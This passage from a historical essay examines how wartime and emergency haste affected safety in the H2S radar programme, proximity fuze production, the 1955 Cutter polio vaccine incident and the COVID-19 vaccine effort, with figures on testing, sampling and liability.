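In the 1980s W. H. Sleigh, a member of TRE's successor, spent a year reconstructing the crash. He interviewed a witness and a former Rolls-Royce engineer who had examined the engine afterwards. Rolls-Royce had found that parts of the valve gear tended to work loose in service. The fix for engines already in use was to undo 48 locking nuts on each, make a small adjustment and retighten them. On V9977 one nut came loose after this work and a valve broke, which let burning fuel spread. The propeller kept turning the dead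 engine, so its pumps kept feeding the fire.

Sleigh investigated more than forty years after the event, when witnesses' memories may have been unreliable. But he and the wartime board blamed the same nut, and their explanation doesn't assume that the crew took risks to keep a radar experiment going.

A fitter could also leave a nut loose in peacetime, and the early Halifax had faults unrelated to radar. Its fuel cut-off valves were on the wrong side of a fireproof bulkhead, and their controls were a long way behind the cockpit. There is no sign that cooperation between TRE and EMI caused the fire.

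Haste is a better explanation for the scale of the loss. The pilot had flown a Halifax for only 13 hours, and the rest of the crew were inexperienced. EMI put three of its leading engineers on one flight in an experimental aircraft. Those on board may have had no parachutes, which would explain why nobody jumped, although the bomber was at about 15,000 feet when the fire began. Boeing took a similar risk with its B-29 experts eight months later and lost them in the same way.

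### The order to hurry

Churchill did not slow the programme down after the crash. In a filmed interview published by Web of Stories, Lovell recalled that the Prime Minister had written to the Air Secretary that same day about good reports of H2S. Lovell could not think where the reports had come from, since he believed there was nothing good to report, although the radar's range had improved a great deal by then. A few weeks later Churchill summoned Lovell and his division leader to Downing Street, where they met several ministers, the head of Bomber Command, Cherwell and Shoenberg. EMI already had a contract for 200 sets. After hearing about the crash, Churchill repeated his demand.

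He wanted the 200 sets by 15 October. The meeting took place on 3 July, two days after the investigators finished their report. Continuing with the radar was reasonable because the fault lay in one engine's maintenance, but the deadline was unrealistic. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, 50 sets had been built by Christmas. TRE had equipped only 24 bombers by New Year's Day.

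The deadline weakened one precaution. Nobody could redesign the klystron version in time, which gave the team a strong argument for dropping that version, and on 15 September Churchill approved the magnetron for use over Germany. Bombers first used H2S on 30 January 1943, to mark targets in Hamburg. German forces captured a set almost intact during its second mission a few nights later.

The decision did less harm than Cherwell had feared. German engineers built a receiver that let night fighters home in on H2S, but British losses were lower after its introduction than before. German copies of centimetre-wave radar had not reached production when the war ended. The decision still exposed every other British and American magnetron radar to the same risk, because they all used the same kind of valve.

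The partnership with the Americans had also given H2S an outside review. Isidor Rabi, a physicist from the Radiation Laboratory, visited TRE two days after the Downing Street meeting and, by Lovell's account, called the system "unscientific and unworkable". American trials over Boston and two other cities had shown nothing on the screen. The British went ahead anyway. When Lovell later looked for the reasons behind Rabi's verdict, he found that nobody else remembered it as so harsh, so it is hard to say how strong a warning it was. H2S did work, but the early sets showed too little detail to be useful over a city as large as Berlin, and in 1943 the team had to start on a shorter-wavelength version.

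### Microwaves and radar workers

Radio waves posed a slower danger. *Three Quarters of a Century of Research on RF Exposure Assessment* traces interest in the subject to the 1920s, when General Electric and Siemens sold machines that treated patients by heating their tissue with radio waves. Engineers therefore knew that strong radio waves could heat the body, but not how much exposure was safe for people who worked beside a radar transmitter every day.

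Military doctors examined small groups of radar workers during the war and found no injuries they could attribute to the waves. Such examinations can detect burns or a common illness, but they can easily miss a disease that is rare or takes years to develop. According to *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety*, the American armed forces began research programmes on the question in the 1950s and 1960s. By then the Radiation Laboratory, which had brought thousands of radar workers together, had been closed for years.

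A report by John McLaughlin, a company doctor at Hughes Aircraft, helped to start the official inquiry. It described cancers, internal bleeding and other illnesses among people who worked near microwaves, and said that all of them complained of headaches. In 1953, after the report had circulated widely, the Naval Research Laboratory was assigned to investigate.

The military then adopted a limit of 10 milliwatts per square centimetre, about a tenth of the power of full sunlight. Herman Schwan, a biophysicist whom the Navy had brought from Germany after the war, derived the figure by calculating how much heat the body could lose without its temperature rising significantly. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, a 2025 paper that argues for stricter rules, objects that the limit rested on this calculation, which is a fair criticism of the method. But McLaughlin's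 cases are weak evidence for a lower limit, because a list of sick workers does not show whether they were sick more often than other people.

Later research has not settled the matter. *5G mobile networks and health*, a 2021 review, found 31 studies of people exposed to radar at work. One surveyed 10,497 men in the Norwegian Navy about their exposure and fertility, and found that the odds of infertility were 1.86 times as high among the exposed. It did not account for time at sea, which could also affect a couple's chances of having children. Another study followed 28,337 Norwegian sailors from 1967 to 2008 and linked recent exposure, but not long-term exposure, to deaths of their babies around birth. The researchers tested many possible links, so one or two could have appeared by chance.

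The delay in setting a limit may therefore have done little harm. But officials in 1942 could not have known that, and they put the transmitters into service about a decade before anyone set one. Any long-term harm would have appeared after the war, in workers who had by then dispersed to many employers.

### One fuze, many firms

The proximity fuze was developed during the same emergency. A fuze is the part of a shell that sets off the explosive. With earlier fuzes, gunners firing at aircraft had to set a timer before each shot, and a small error in estimating the target's range made the shell burst in the wrong place. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio that sent out waves and triggered the explosive when the echo from an aircraft became strong enough.

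In the summer of 1940, American officials learned that two big electronics manufacturers were sending the British thousands of vacuum tubes and photoelectric cells, and guessed that the parts were for a fuze of this kind. The Tizard Mission confirmed the guess and described Britain's disappointing progress, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

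In August the National Defense Research Committee had set up a group called Section T, under the physicist Merle Tuve, to develop a fuze for naval guns. In 1942 Johns Hopkins University took over its administration and it became the Applied Physics Laboratory. Section T tried several kinds of sensor and set five companies to work on tubes that could survive being fired from a gun.

Production began long before the fuze worked well. *VT Fuzes* (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), a chapter of an official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, reports that the bureau committed more than $50 million before anyone had tested a fuze against a real target. This was concurrency, as with the B-29. The bureau also decided to accept fuzes even if only half of them worked, a very low standard for ammunition, because it reasoned that they would still be far better than time fuzes.

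| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 1942 | Fuzes from a trial assembly line, fired over water | 52% worked |
| April 1942 | Small aircraft hung from a balloon | Successful |
| Summer 1942 | Factory-made fuzes | 70% worked |
| 12 August 1942 | Three radio-controlled aircraft, attacked from the cruiser *Cleveland* | Four bursts destroyed all three |

The *Cleveland* trial ended early because the ship ran out of targets. Howeth, who was on board, notes that only about a tenth of the gun crews had any experience. Three aircraft were a small sample, but together with the earlier results they were enough evidence for a fuze that had to work only half the time. Mass production started that autumn.

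By the end of 1944, 87 companies were making fuzes or their parts under direct contracts with the bureau. Crosley, Sylvania, RCA, Eastman Kodak and McQuay-Norris did the final assembly. They made more than 22 million fuzes, and the price per fuze fell from $732 to $18.

### The limit on muzzle bursts

The Navy would have accepted half the fuzes failing to go off near a target, but it was far stricter about shells that burst as they left the gun, because these could kill the gun's own crew. The standard was no more than one such burst in a million rounds, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *APL and the VT Fuze*.

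The first production fuzes went to a naval depot at Mare Island in California, which fitted them into shells. In October 1942 about 500 arrived each day. The Navy flew a tenth of them to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, where gunners test-fired them while the rest accumulated at the depot. The Navy waited until the depot had 5,000 shells, in mid-November, before sending them to the Pacific.

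Fifty shots a day were enough to check reliability. If half the fuzes in a day's batch worked, a sample of 50 would usually give between 18 and 32 successes. A bad batch, in which only a quarter worked, would usually give fewer than 20.

The same shots could not show that the fuze met the safety standard. By mid-November Dahlgren could have fired roughly 500 fuzes from this stock. Even if none had burst early, the true rate of early bursts could plausibly have been as high as one in 170. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million, the gunners would have had to fire about three million shells without an early burst.

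The laboratory therefore also tested the parts that kept a shell from exploding too soon. Every day it sampled these safety devices, checked that they would hold until the shell was clear of the gun, and tested them again after rough handling. It repeated the safety work when the design changed, which happened often. The American and British forces needed 30 models between them for different guns, and the engineers worried that each change might introduce a new danger.

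A hidden fault in the shared design would have reached every ship with the fuze. The Navy limited this risk at first by sending the early shells to only three ships, along with three of the laboratory's scientists, whom it had commissioned as officers. On 5 January 1943 one of the ships, the cruiser *Helena*, shot down a Japanese bomber. The Allies waited about six months before introducing the fuze in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, mainly because they feared the Germans would learn to jam it. The laboratory also wanted time to correct any defects that appeared in the Pacific.

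For similar reasons, the Allied chiefs of staff banned the fuze over land, where the enemy might recover a dud, until German flying bombs began hitting London in June 1944. Aircraft had carried the magnetron over Germany within five months of Churchill's approval.

In 1943 a quarter of the five-inch anti-aircraft shells the Navy fired had proximity fuzes, and those shells accounted for 51% of the aircraft shot down by five-inch guns. Per round, they were about three times as effective as shells with time fuzes, though some of the difference may have come from gunners saving them for easier targets. Even in 1945 perhaps 30% of the shells with proximity fuzes were duds, according to a passage quoted in Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze*.

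The laboratory's history of its own work calls the safety measures against muzzle bursts successful but gives no count of accidents.

### Who could stop the line

Haste removed some ordinary controls. Tuve told his staff to save time and not worry about money, and the head of the bureau let production officers ignore paperwork that might slow them down. Crosley once told Section T that changing a resistor would take two weeks and require new blueprints and seven approvals. One of the section's scientists went to the assembly line and found that the workers only needed a different basket of parts. Secrecy also weakened record-keeping, because officials gave instructions by word of mouth when they could.

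Government research staff, however, handled testing and quality control, while company engineers ran the assembly lines and the bureau's research division approved design changes, according to Rowland and Boyd. The government and company engineers often quarrelled. Defense Media Network reports that the laboratory inspected plants and shut several down because their components were not good enough.

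In a letter of September 1944, Tuve described a company that had made two million tubes of such poor quality that they made the fuzes unreliable. The tubes went into storage and production stopped early in 1943. Other tube makers could not produce enough, and eventually the bureau bought only from Sylvania, which spread the work over 23 plants. Having several firms start on the same part made it easier to reject a bad supplier, but by the end of the war the programme had no other supplier if Sylvania failed.

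The threat to gun crews only partly explains why the safety tests were kept. A faulty engine can also kill its users, yet Wright cut its engine tests at Lockland, where it was mostly inspecting its own work. Section T, by contrast, had its own test range and staff, and it could hold up a supplier without losing sales.

Testing a fuze was also cheap and quick. Gunners could fire 50 in a day and know the result at once, and if a batch failed, the Navy lost only some ammunition. By contrast, when Boeing found a fault in the B-29, mechanics had to rebuild bombers that were already on the airfield.

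Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, credits the programme's success to putting research, trial production, testing and quality control under one laboratory. In Germany, he writes, rival groups split important projects and firms found it hard to cooperate. But Allard was a naval historian writing in the laboratory's own journal, and German weapons projects had many other troubles. Tuve did not want all the responsibility. In September 1941 he complained that it was "absurd" to expect civilians to foresee every problem with a new weapon, and demanded that experienced officers take part.

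The same bureau provides a closer comparison. In October 1942 it adopted a British gunsight for aircraft turrets and, to save time, split the work of adapting it between two companies. Rowland and Boyd say that splitting the work delayed the sight and led to an unusual number of changes after production had started. Manufacture began in the autumn of 1943, but the drawings were only 90% complete the following February.

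## The polio vaccine of 1955

Polio is a viral infection that can paralyse its victims, many of them children. In the United States it spread mainly from May to the end of summer. The 1952 epidemic was the worst on record, with nearly 58,000 reported cases (The Clinical Times, *Salk Inactivated Polio Vaccine Field Trial (Francis Report)*) and about 21,000 people left paralysed (PharmaLive, *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago*, 2015).

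Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and soaking it in formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone. The dead virus still prompted the body to make antibodies. But if some of the virus survived the formaldehyde, an injection could give a child polio.

### One customer, one protocol

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for Salk's research with money from its March of Dimes appeals. Salk's laboratory could not make enough vaccine for a national trial, so the Foundation turned to drug manufacturers, and in February 1954 it sent ten of them production standards based on Salk's methods. Parke Davis, Eli Lilly, Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore agreed to take part, and Sharp & Dohme joined later, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

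Each firm had a contract with the Foundation, so the rivals did not need agreements with one another. They did not need patent licences either. AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026) recounts that Salk told a television interviewer there was no patent and asked, "Could you patent the sun?"

The firms shared a good deal of information at first. In March 1954, two of the first six lots (batches of vaccine made and tested together) failed the government's safety tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The firms met with Salk, the Foundation and government scientists to discuss the failures, and the Foundation's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks. In November the firms met again because a preservative was weakening the vaccine. They stopped using the preservative and discarded several million doses.

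The manufacturers' knowledge was still uneven. Parke Davis and Lilly had been working with Salk since the autumn of 1953, while the others started later from written instructions. For the later commercial vaccine, the manufacturers worked from a five-page recipe that left room for different methods, according to Gavi's book review *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*. When the firms began making vaccine for sale, nobody required them to report the lots in which they had found live virus, and they stopped sharing this information, which turned out to be crucial.

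The Foundation paid for this production before it knew whether the vaccine worked. In August 1954 it ordered up to 27 million millilitres, enough for 27 million injections, because the firms could not afford to keep their production lines running without a licence or a buyer. *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (Brandt, 1978) puts the cost at $9 million. This was concurrency, but the main risk was financial, since the Foundation would have paid for vaccine it could not use if the trial had failed.

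### The 1954 trial

The Foundation chose Thomas Francis, a University of Michigan scientist who had once taught Salk, to evaluate the vaccine. According to PBS's *The Day Polio Began Losing Its Grip on America*, Francis insisted on no interference from the Foundation, a placebo group at least as large as the vaccinated group, and a double-blind design, in which neither the children nor those assessing them knew who had received the vaccine. Salk objected strongly to the placebo because he thought it wrong to withhold a vaccine he already believed would work. He called the double-blind design a "fetish of orthodoxy".

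The final plan was a compromise. In 84 areas, volunteers received either vaccine or placebo. In another 127, researchers compared vaccinated children with children who received no injection. The second design was easier to run but less reliable, because families who volunteered differed in income and living conditions from those who did not.

The trial began on 26 April 1954, and more than 1.8 million children took part. More than 400,000 received the vaccine and about 200,000 received a placebo. The vaccine was 80 to 90% effective against paralytic polio in areas that used a placebo and 60 to 80% in the others. Time reported 71 cases of paralytic polio among the vaccinated children, none of which investigators blamed on the vaccine.

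Two rules protected the children from live virus. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each had to test every lot before the Foundation would use it. A firm also had to make eleven consecutive lots without live virus before the Foundation would accept any of them.

In March 1954 William Workman, who ran the government laboratory, recommended postponing the trial because he thought an occasional lot could pass the tests and still contain live virus. He wanted stricter specifications. Brandt writes that the Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, instead kept the tests as they were and added the second rule, the eleven-lot requirement.

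The trial used vaccine from only two manufacturers, Parke Davis and Lilly. Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore had also made lots that passed, but the Foundation used only the two largest producers to reduce variation. The trial was therefore strong evidence that the vaccine could be safe, but much weaker evidence that the other firms could make it safely.

### The rules that lapsed on 12 April

Francis announced the results in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 12 April 1955. Consultants met there the same day and unanimously recommended licensing the vaccine. Oveta Culp Hobby, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, then signed licences for six firms. Many later accounts say five, probably because only five firms' vaccine reached children that spring.

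The government had prepared for a quick decision. Its laboratory had sent the manufacturers draft requirements in May 1954, inspected their factories over the following months, and begun reviewing production records in January. But the final requirements left out several of the Foundation's rules. City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce* identifies two, the eleven-lot rule and a duty to report difficulty killing the virus.

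| Safeguard | 1954 trial | April 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer tests each lot | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Government tests each lot for live virus | Yes | About half the lots | Skipped for the rest |
| Salk's laboratory tests each lot | Yes | No | Skipped |
| Eleven clean lots in a row | Yes | No | Skipped |
| Firm reports trouble killing the virus | Yes | No | Skipped |
| Officials watch for polio after vaccination | Yes | Yes | Kept |

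Brandt writes that the government did not use its right to make spot checks. But according to the Public Health Service's own figures, its laboratory looked for live virus in cell cultures from about half the lots before release and completed monkey tests on six. It relied on the manufacturers' paperwork for the other lots.

Haste explains only part of this. Victor Haas, the director of the institute that included the laboratory, argued in a memo that May that intensive government testing should be temporary. Once a firm had shown that it could make a safe product, he wrote, inspections, paperwork and occasional tests were enough. He thought continuous government testing would weaken manufacturers' sense of responsibility. This was an ordinary way to regulate an established product, but Cutter's vaccine had never been part of the trial that was supposed to justify this approach.

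The stricter rules had also been the Foundation's, and the government did not adopt them when it issued the licences. The Foundation might still have kept them as conditions of purchase, since its programme provided about nine in ten of the first injections given by 27 April.

Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy* reports that Eddy, a scientist at the Laboratory of Biologics Control, found in August 1954 that three of six samples of Cutter's vaccine had paralysed test monkeys, and that she told her supervisor, Workman. Cutter received its licence anyway. The Public Health Service's published calendar of events lists the failed lots of March 1954 and six later lots that passed, but not Eddy's result. Even if Cutter never sold vaccine from the lots she tested, three failures in six suggested that the firm could not reliably kill the virus, which would have been a reason to stop under the eleven-lot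 rule.

### A straight line on logarithmic paper

Salk believed that formaldehyde killed the same proportion of the surviving virus in each equal period. This would give a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each step down means a tenfold drop in virus. Time's *Medicine* explains that laboratories could measure the surviving virus only during the first few days. After that, too little was left to detect, so Salk extended the line to estimate when all the virus would be dead.

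Suppose each millilitre starts with 10 million live virus particles and formaldehyde kills 90% of those remaining each day. After seven days, an average of one live particle per millilitre is left. If the kill rate stays constant, six more days will reduce this to one per million millilitres.

This works only if the formaldehyde can reach every particle equally well. Offit (2005) explains in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* that poor filtration had left clumps of cell debris in Cutter's vaccine, which shielded some of the virus. If the clumps in the example protect one particle in ten billion, the first week's measurements will look normal, but around day ten the line will flatten at 0.001 live particles per millilitre, and further treatment will have little effect.

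There had been warnings that the method was unreliable. Albert Milzer, a scientist in Chicago, had tried to reproduce Salk's vaccine before the trial and repeatedly found live virus in it. Offit points out that all five firms whose vaccine reached the public had trouble getting the straight-line decline in live virus that Salk's theory predicted. Salk kept defending his theory and said his own laboratory could produce safe vaccine every time.

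### What a small sample can find

If the virus does not die on schedule, the last defence is to test the finished vaccine. But a test can find live virus only if there is some in the sample. If live particles are scattered at random, the chance that a sample contains at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−cV)

where c is the average number of live particles per millilitre and V is the number of millilitres tested. The average number in the sample is cV, and e^(−cV) is the chance that it contains none.

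With c = 0.001, a 60 ml sample contains an average of 0.06 live particles, so P is about 6% and the test would pass the lot 94% of the time. Yet an average lot in April 1955 held about 260,000 ml, and at this concentration it would contain about 260 live particles. With a dose of 1 ml, about one child in a thousand would receive a live particle.

The formula also shows how much protection the 1954 rules could add. The figures below assume that each laboratory tests 60 ml, detects every live particle in its sample, and receives lots that are all equally contaminated.

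| Testing | Total volume | Chance of finding live virus |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one lot | 60 ml | 6% |
| Three laboratories, one lot | 180 ml | 16% |
| One laboratory, eleven lots | 660 ml | 48% |
| Three laboratories, eleven lots | 1,980 ml | 86% |

Clumping makes detection even less likely. If the surviving particles stick together in groups of ten, there are a tenth as many groups to find, and a 60 ml sample has only about a 0.6% chance of containing one. The Navy had faced a similar problem with the proximity fuze, when test-firing could not rule out very rare early bursts.

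Cutter's actual failures were much easier to detect. According to Brandt, the firm found live virus in nine of its 27 lots. It discarded those nine and, as the rules allowed, sent the government records only for the lots that passed. If each lot had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, Cutter's chance of making eleven clean lots in a row would have been only about 1%. A firm could pass more easily if its failures came close together, but the 1954 rules would very probably have stopped Cutter, or at least revealed its difficulties.

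### The outbreak

On 25 April, the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. The next day, it learned of five more cases in California. On 27 April, Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. He had no legal power to order a recall, but the firm agreed and contacted all its distributors within an hour.

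Polio was already circulating in some states, so investigators had to work out whether the vaccine had caused the cases. They counted 35 cases among children who had received Cutter's vaccine in school clinics, when past years suggested there should have been five. In 43 of 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis had started in the limb that received the injection. The same was true of only one of ten cases among people who had received Lilly's vaccine.

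*A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) gives the most detailed early count. It links Cutter's vaccine to 204 cases, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were other people in the children's communities. Later counts are higher. Brandt gives 260 cases, and Offit estimates that the vaccine left 200 people permanently paralysed and gave 70,000 a mild form of the disease.

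The danger varied greatly between lots. Two of Cutter's lots supplied about three in ten of the roughly 405,000 inoculations but accounted for at least 138 of the 204 cases. Another lot, given to 34,000 people, was not linked to any cases. One lot's test results were therefore a poor guide to the safety of the next, which is why a firm's record over many lots was so important.

Cutter's vaccine may not have been the only one that caused polio. Among schoolchildren who received Wyeth's vaccine, the Public Health Service found 11 cases where it expected two, and Wyeth withdrew the rest of one suspect lot. The government mentioned this in its June report but thought the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. Its more detailed analysis that August, *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955), was marked "not for publication".

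### The firms open their records

At first, government advisers thought vaccination with the other firms' products could continue. On 5 and 6 May, technical staff from all six manufacturers met some of these advisers and handed over data on their whole production, including lots they had never submitted for approval. The advisers now saw that live virus had been found fairly often after the formaldehyde should have killed it. On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending all polio vaccination.

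The firms' combined records suggested that Salk's method was less predictable than everyone had assumed, but a firm looking only at its own failures could have blamed its equipment or staff. The firms had shared this kind of information in March 1954, when the Foundation was preparing its trial. If they had continued sharing it, the government might have discovered the problem before April 1955 without asking them to reveal much about their costs or customers.

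Sharing a protocol made the outbreak more likely in one respect, because all the firms relied on the same assumption about how the virus died and the same weak tests. But the danger also depended on how each firm carried out the work. The Public Health Service found no unusual number of cases after vaccination with products from Parke Davis or Lilly, the two firms that had worked longest with Salk, although about 2.5 million people received Lilly's. Pitman-Moore started later and also had no clear excess of cases, so experience cannot be the whole explanation.

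On 27 May the government announced new requirements, which all six firms supported. Manufacturers had to take samples more uniformly and do more tests at two critical stages, including a test on vaccine in its final containers. Government scientists would work in the factories. According to Time's *Medicine*, manufacturers had previously tested only small samples, and the government now received samples of every batch instead of relying mostly on written reports.

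The Public Health Service argued that simply repeating the manufacturers' tests would add little safety, and that checks during production and more sensitive tests would add more. Repetition would have helped with the sampling problem, because each extra sample increases the volume tested. But it would not have corrected a test that could not detect the virus properly, and officials admitted that they did not yet know how long to watch a cell culture before declaring it clean.

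### Was there time to wait?

Polio paralysed about 58 people a day on average in 1952. At that rate, polio would have taken less than four days to paralyse as many people as Cutter's vaccine did. The comparison exaggerates the harm from delay, because the vaccine was not fully effective and the first doses could reach only a small part of the population. Still, the polio season was about to begin, and children needed time to receive more than one injection. Waiting until the following year would probably have done far more harm than Cutter's vaccine did.

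However, the government could have delayed the vaccine's release without waiting a year. The Foundation had delayed its trial by only four weeks when the first lots failed in 1954, and officials wrote the new rules within three weeks of the suspension. Those rules slowed production. By 8 July the government had released only about 1.8 million millilitres under them, so a careful start in April would also have meant fewer doses that summer.

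The hurried start also failed to reach the planned 20 million children. Time reported late that summer that 6.5 million had received the vaccine. The government could also have released lots from Parke Davis and Lilly first, since both had supplied the trial, and held back the other firms' lots until those firms had met the eleven-lot rule. That would have protected many children before the summer peak without relying on unproven firms.

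### Liable without negligence

The families of two paralysed children, Anne Gottsdanker and James Phipps, sued Cutter. Time reported that at the 1958 trial the Nobel prizewinner Wendell Stanley testified that he had often seen the virus depart from Salk's straight line, and called the tests used before the outbreak "grossly inadequate". The jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent under the conditions of the time.

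The jury nevertheless voted 11 to 1 to award the two families a total of $147,300 in damages. The judge had explained that selling a product carried an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that it was fit for use. Vaccine that gave children polio broke this promise even if the manufacturer had been careful.

Cutter appealed, arguing in part that such strict liability would discourage firms from developing new medicines. On 12 July 1960 the California District Court of Appeal upheld the awards in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*. The court thought Cutter's argument might have merit if a vaccine had merely failed to prevent a disease, but gave it little weight when the vaccine had caused the disease.

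Offit argues that this ruling did more harm than good because it allowed lawsuits with little scientific basis and drove companies out of vaccine manufacture. He praises the compensation system that Congress created in 1986, which uses a tax on each dose to pay people injured by vaccines. Congress later gave makers of some emergency products, including the COVID-19 vaccines, broader protection from liability.

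The ruling did give manufacturers more reason to look for dangers that the shared protocol had missed. Cutter had broken no rule by not disclosing its nine failed lots, and the jury accepted that it had met the standards of the time, but it still had to pay damages.

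## The COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2021

Rulings like the one against Cutter made insurers wary of vaccines, which nearly stopped a national vaccination programme in 1976. Congress kept the programme going by making the government the defendant in lawsuits instead of the manufacturers. A later, stronger law protected the companies that made COVID-19 vaccines.

### The liability shield

In February 1976 an Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling one found in pigs. Health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and in March President Ford announced that the government would offer vaccine to every American. The manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover claims over the vaccine, and the manufacturers would not sell it without insurance. In August Congress passed a law under which injured people would sue the federal government, which could recover its costs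 from a negligent manufacturer.

Vaccination began on 1 October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials halted the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, so the vaccine had almost no benefit to outweigh even that small risk.

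Congress went further in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005. Once the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration, people can't sue those who make, distribute or give a listed emergency product, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. For most products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, people can use that exception to sue a manufacturer only if the government has taken enforcement action over the conduct. Injured people can apply to a federal fund instead, normally within a year. The Secretary issued a declaration for COVID-19 products in March 2020.

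Experience in 1976 had shown that without some legal protection, companies might refuse to supply a vaccine at all. But the liability shield also removed much of the pressure that the Cutter ruling had put on manufacturers, so safety in 2020 depended heavily on the FDA and on the companies' concern for their reputations.

### What the companies shared

In May 2020 the U.S. government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up vaccine development and production. The program had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year and supported six vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

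The six vaccines used three technologies. Moderna's vaccine and the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech carried messenger RNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the spike protein on the virus's surface. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless modified cold virus to carry similar instructions. The vaccines from Novavax and from a partnership of Sanofi and GSK contained the protein itself. Officials chose several technologies so that the programme could continue if one failed, although all six depended on the spike protein being the right target.

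The companies kept their own vaccine designs but shared much of the testing. The National Institutes of Health helped Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax run trials with similar protocols. A common board of outside experts watched for safety problems, and central laboratories measured immune responses in the same way. This made the results easier to compare without making the vaccines more alike. In 1955, by contrast, the polio vaccine makers had shared a production method, which spread its weaknesses to all of them.

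Pfizer ran its own trial with its own safety board, so it offers a partial comparison with the companies that shared more. It was in as much of a hurry as Moderna, had to meet the same FDA standard, and finished shortly before it with almost the same result. Shared testing did not noticeably weaken Moderna's trial, although a comparison of two companies can't establish much more than that.

Six companies developing antibody treatments, which give patients ready-made antibodies against the virus, wanted to share information about factories. On 15 July 2020, Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK asked the Justice Department for a business review letter on the plan. Eight days later Delrahim (2020), the head of the Antitrust Division, replied that the department did not intend to challenge it.

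The companies expected demand to exceed what any one of them could make. By one estimate, the minimum need was 25 million doses a year, compared with the roughly 53 million doses of all antibody drugs that Americans used in 2019. Preparing a factory for a particular antibody could take months, so the companies wanted to know in advance which plants could make whichever treatments succeeded. They could share information about their plants' technical details, their raw material supplies, and the capacity each had independently set aside for COVID-19. They could not share prices, production costs or research plans. The department's assurance lasted one year.

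Delrahim acknowledged that the review was less thorough than usual. The letter's conditions did not cover safety, but a footnote let the companies discuss whether a factory was making anything that could contaminate the antibodies, because these quality checks raised no antitrust concern. In September Amgen agreed to help make Lilly's antibodies.

Merck went further in March 2021, when it agreed, with government funding, to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The agreement was easier because Merck had abandoned its own vaccine candidates in January and no longer had one to protect.

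### Where the time came from

Vaccine developers normally work in sequence, finishing one stage before paying for the next. Two companies told GAO that they worked this way partly to limit their financial risk. In 2020 the government took on much of that risk, so companies could run stages at the same time and start mass production before they knew whether a vaccine worked.

The table follows the usual order, except that production is near the end. GAO describes most of the changes in development.

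| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | Some ran alongside human trials, and data on related vaccines replaced others | Overlapped or skipped |
| First small human trials | Before large trials | Early results came first, but large trials began before the small ones ended | Overlapped |
| Review before the large trial | About six months at one company | Three weeks at that company | Shortened |
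| Search for the lowest effective dose | Before the large trial | One company put it off | Deferred |
| Large trial with a placebo | Before public use | Before public use | Kept |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months before a licence | A median of two months before emergency use, with more afterwards | Partly deferred |
| Full licence | Before public use | August 2021 for Pfizer's vaccine | Deferred |
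| Mass production | After a successful trial | During the trials | Overlapped |
| Release of each lot | FDA clears it | Manufacturer sends its test results to the FDA before distribution | Shortened |
| Monitoring of side effects | After release | After release | Kept |

The animal studies were the weakest point. At least half the companies began injecting people before they had finished certain safety and efficacy studies in animals. One company argued that it needed no separate toxicity studies because more than ten earlier studies had found no problems with vaccines built the same way. Those studies are reasonable evidence about the technology, though weaker evidence about a new vaccine that uses it. Some companies also used studies that did not follow the formal rules for laboratory records and quality. One said it had no alternative because too few laboratories were secure enough to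 handle the virus.

All six companies still collected safety and antibody results from a small number of people before starting a large trial. GAO could not verify every company's answers with documents, and it did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal standard for approval, which was for the FDA to judge.

### Nine rivals promise to wait

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unlicensed product if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. This test is looser than the one for a licence, and the FDA decides how much evidence is enough.

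By the end of August 2020 that decision had become political. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said the agency might authorise a vaccine before phase 3, the final stage of trials, was complete. President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine could arrive before the election on 3 November. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, cites a poll in which 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving the approval process.

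On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint pledge, which Pfizer published. They promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial designed to meet regulators' requirements had shown that the vaccine was safe and effective.

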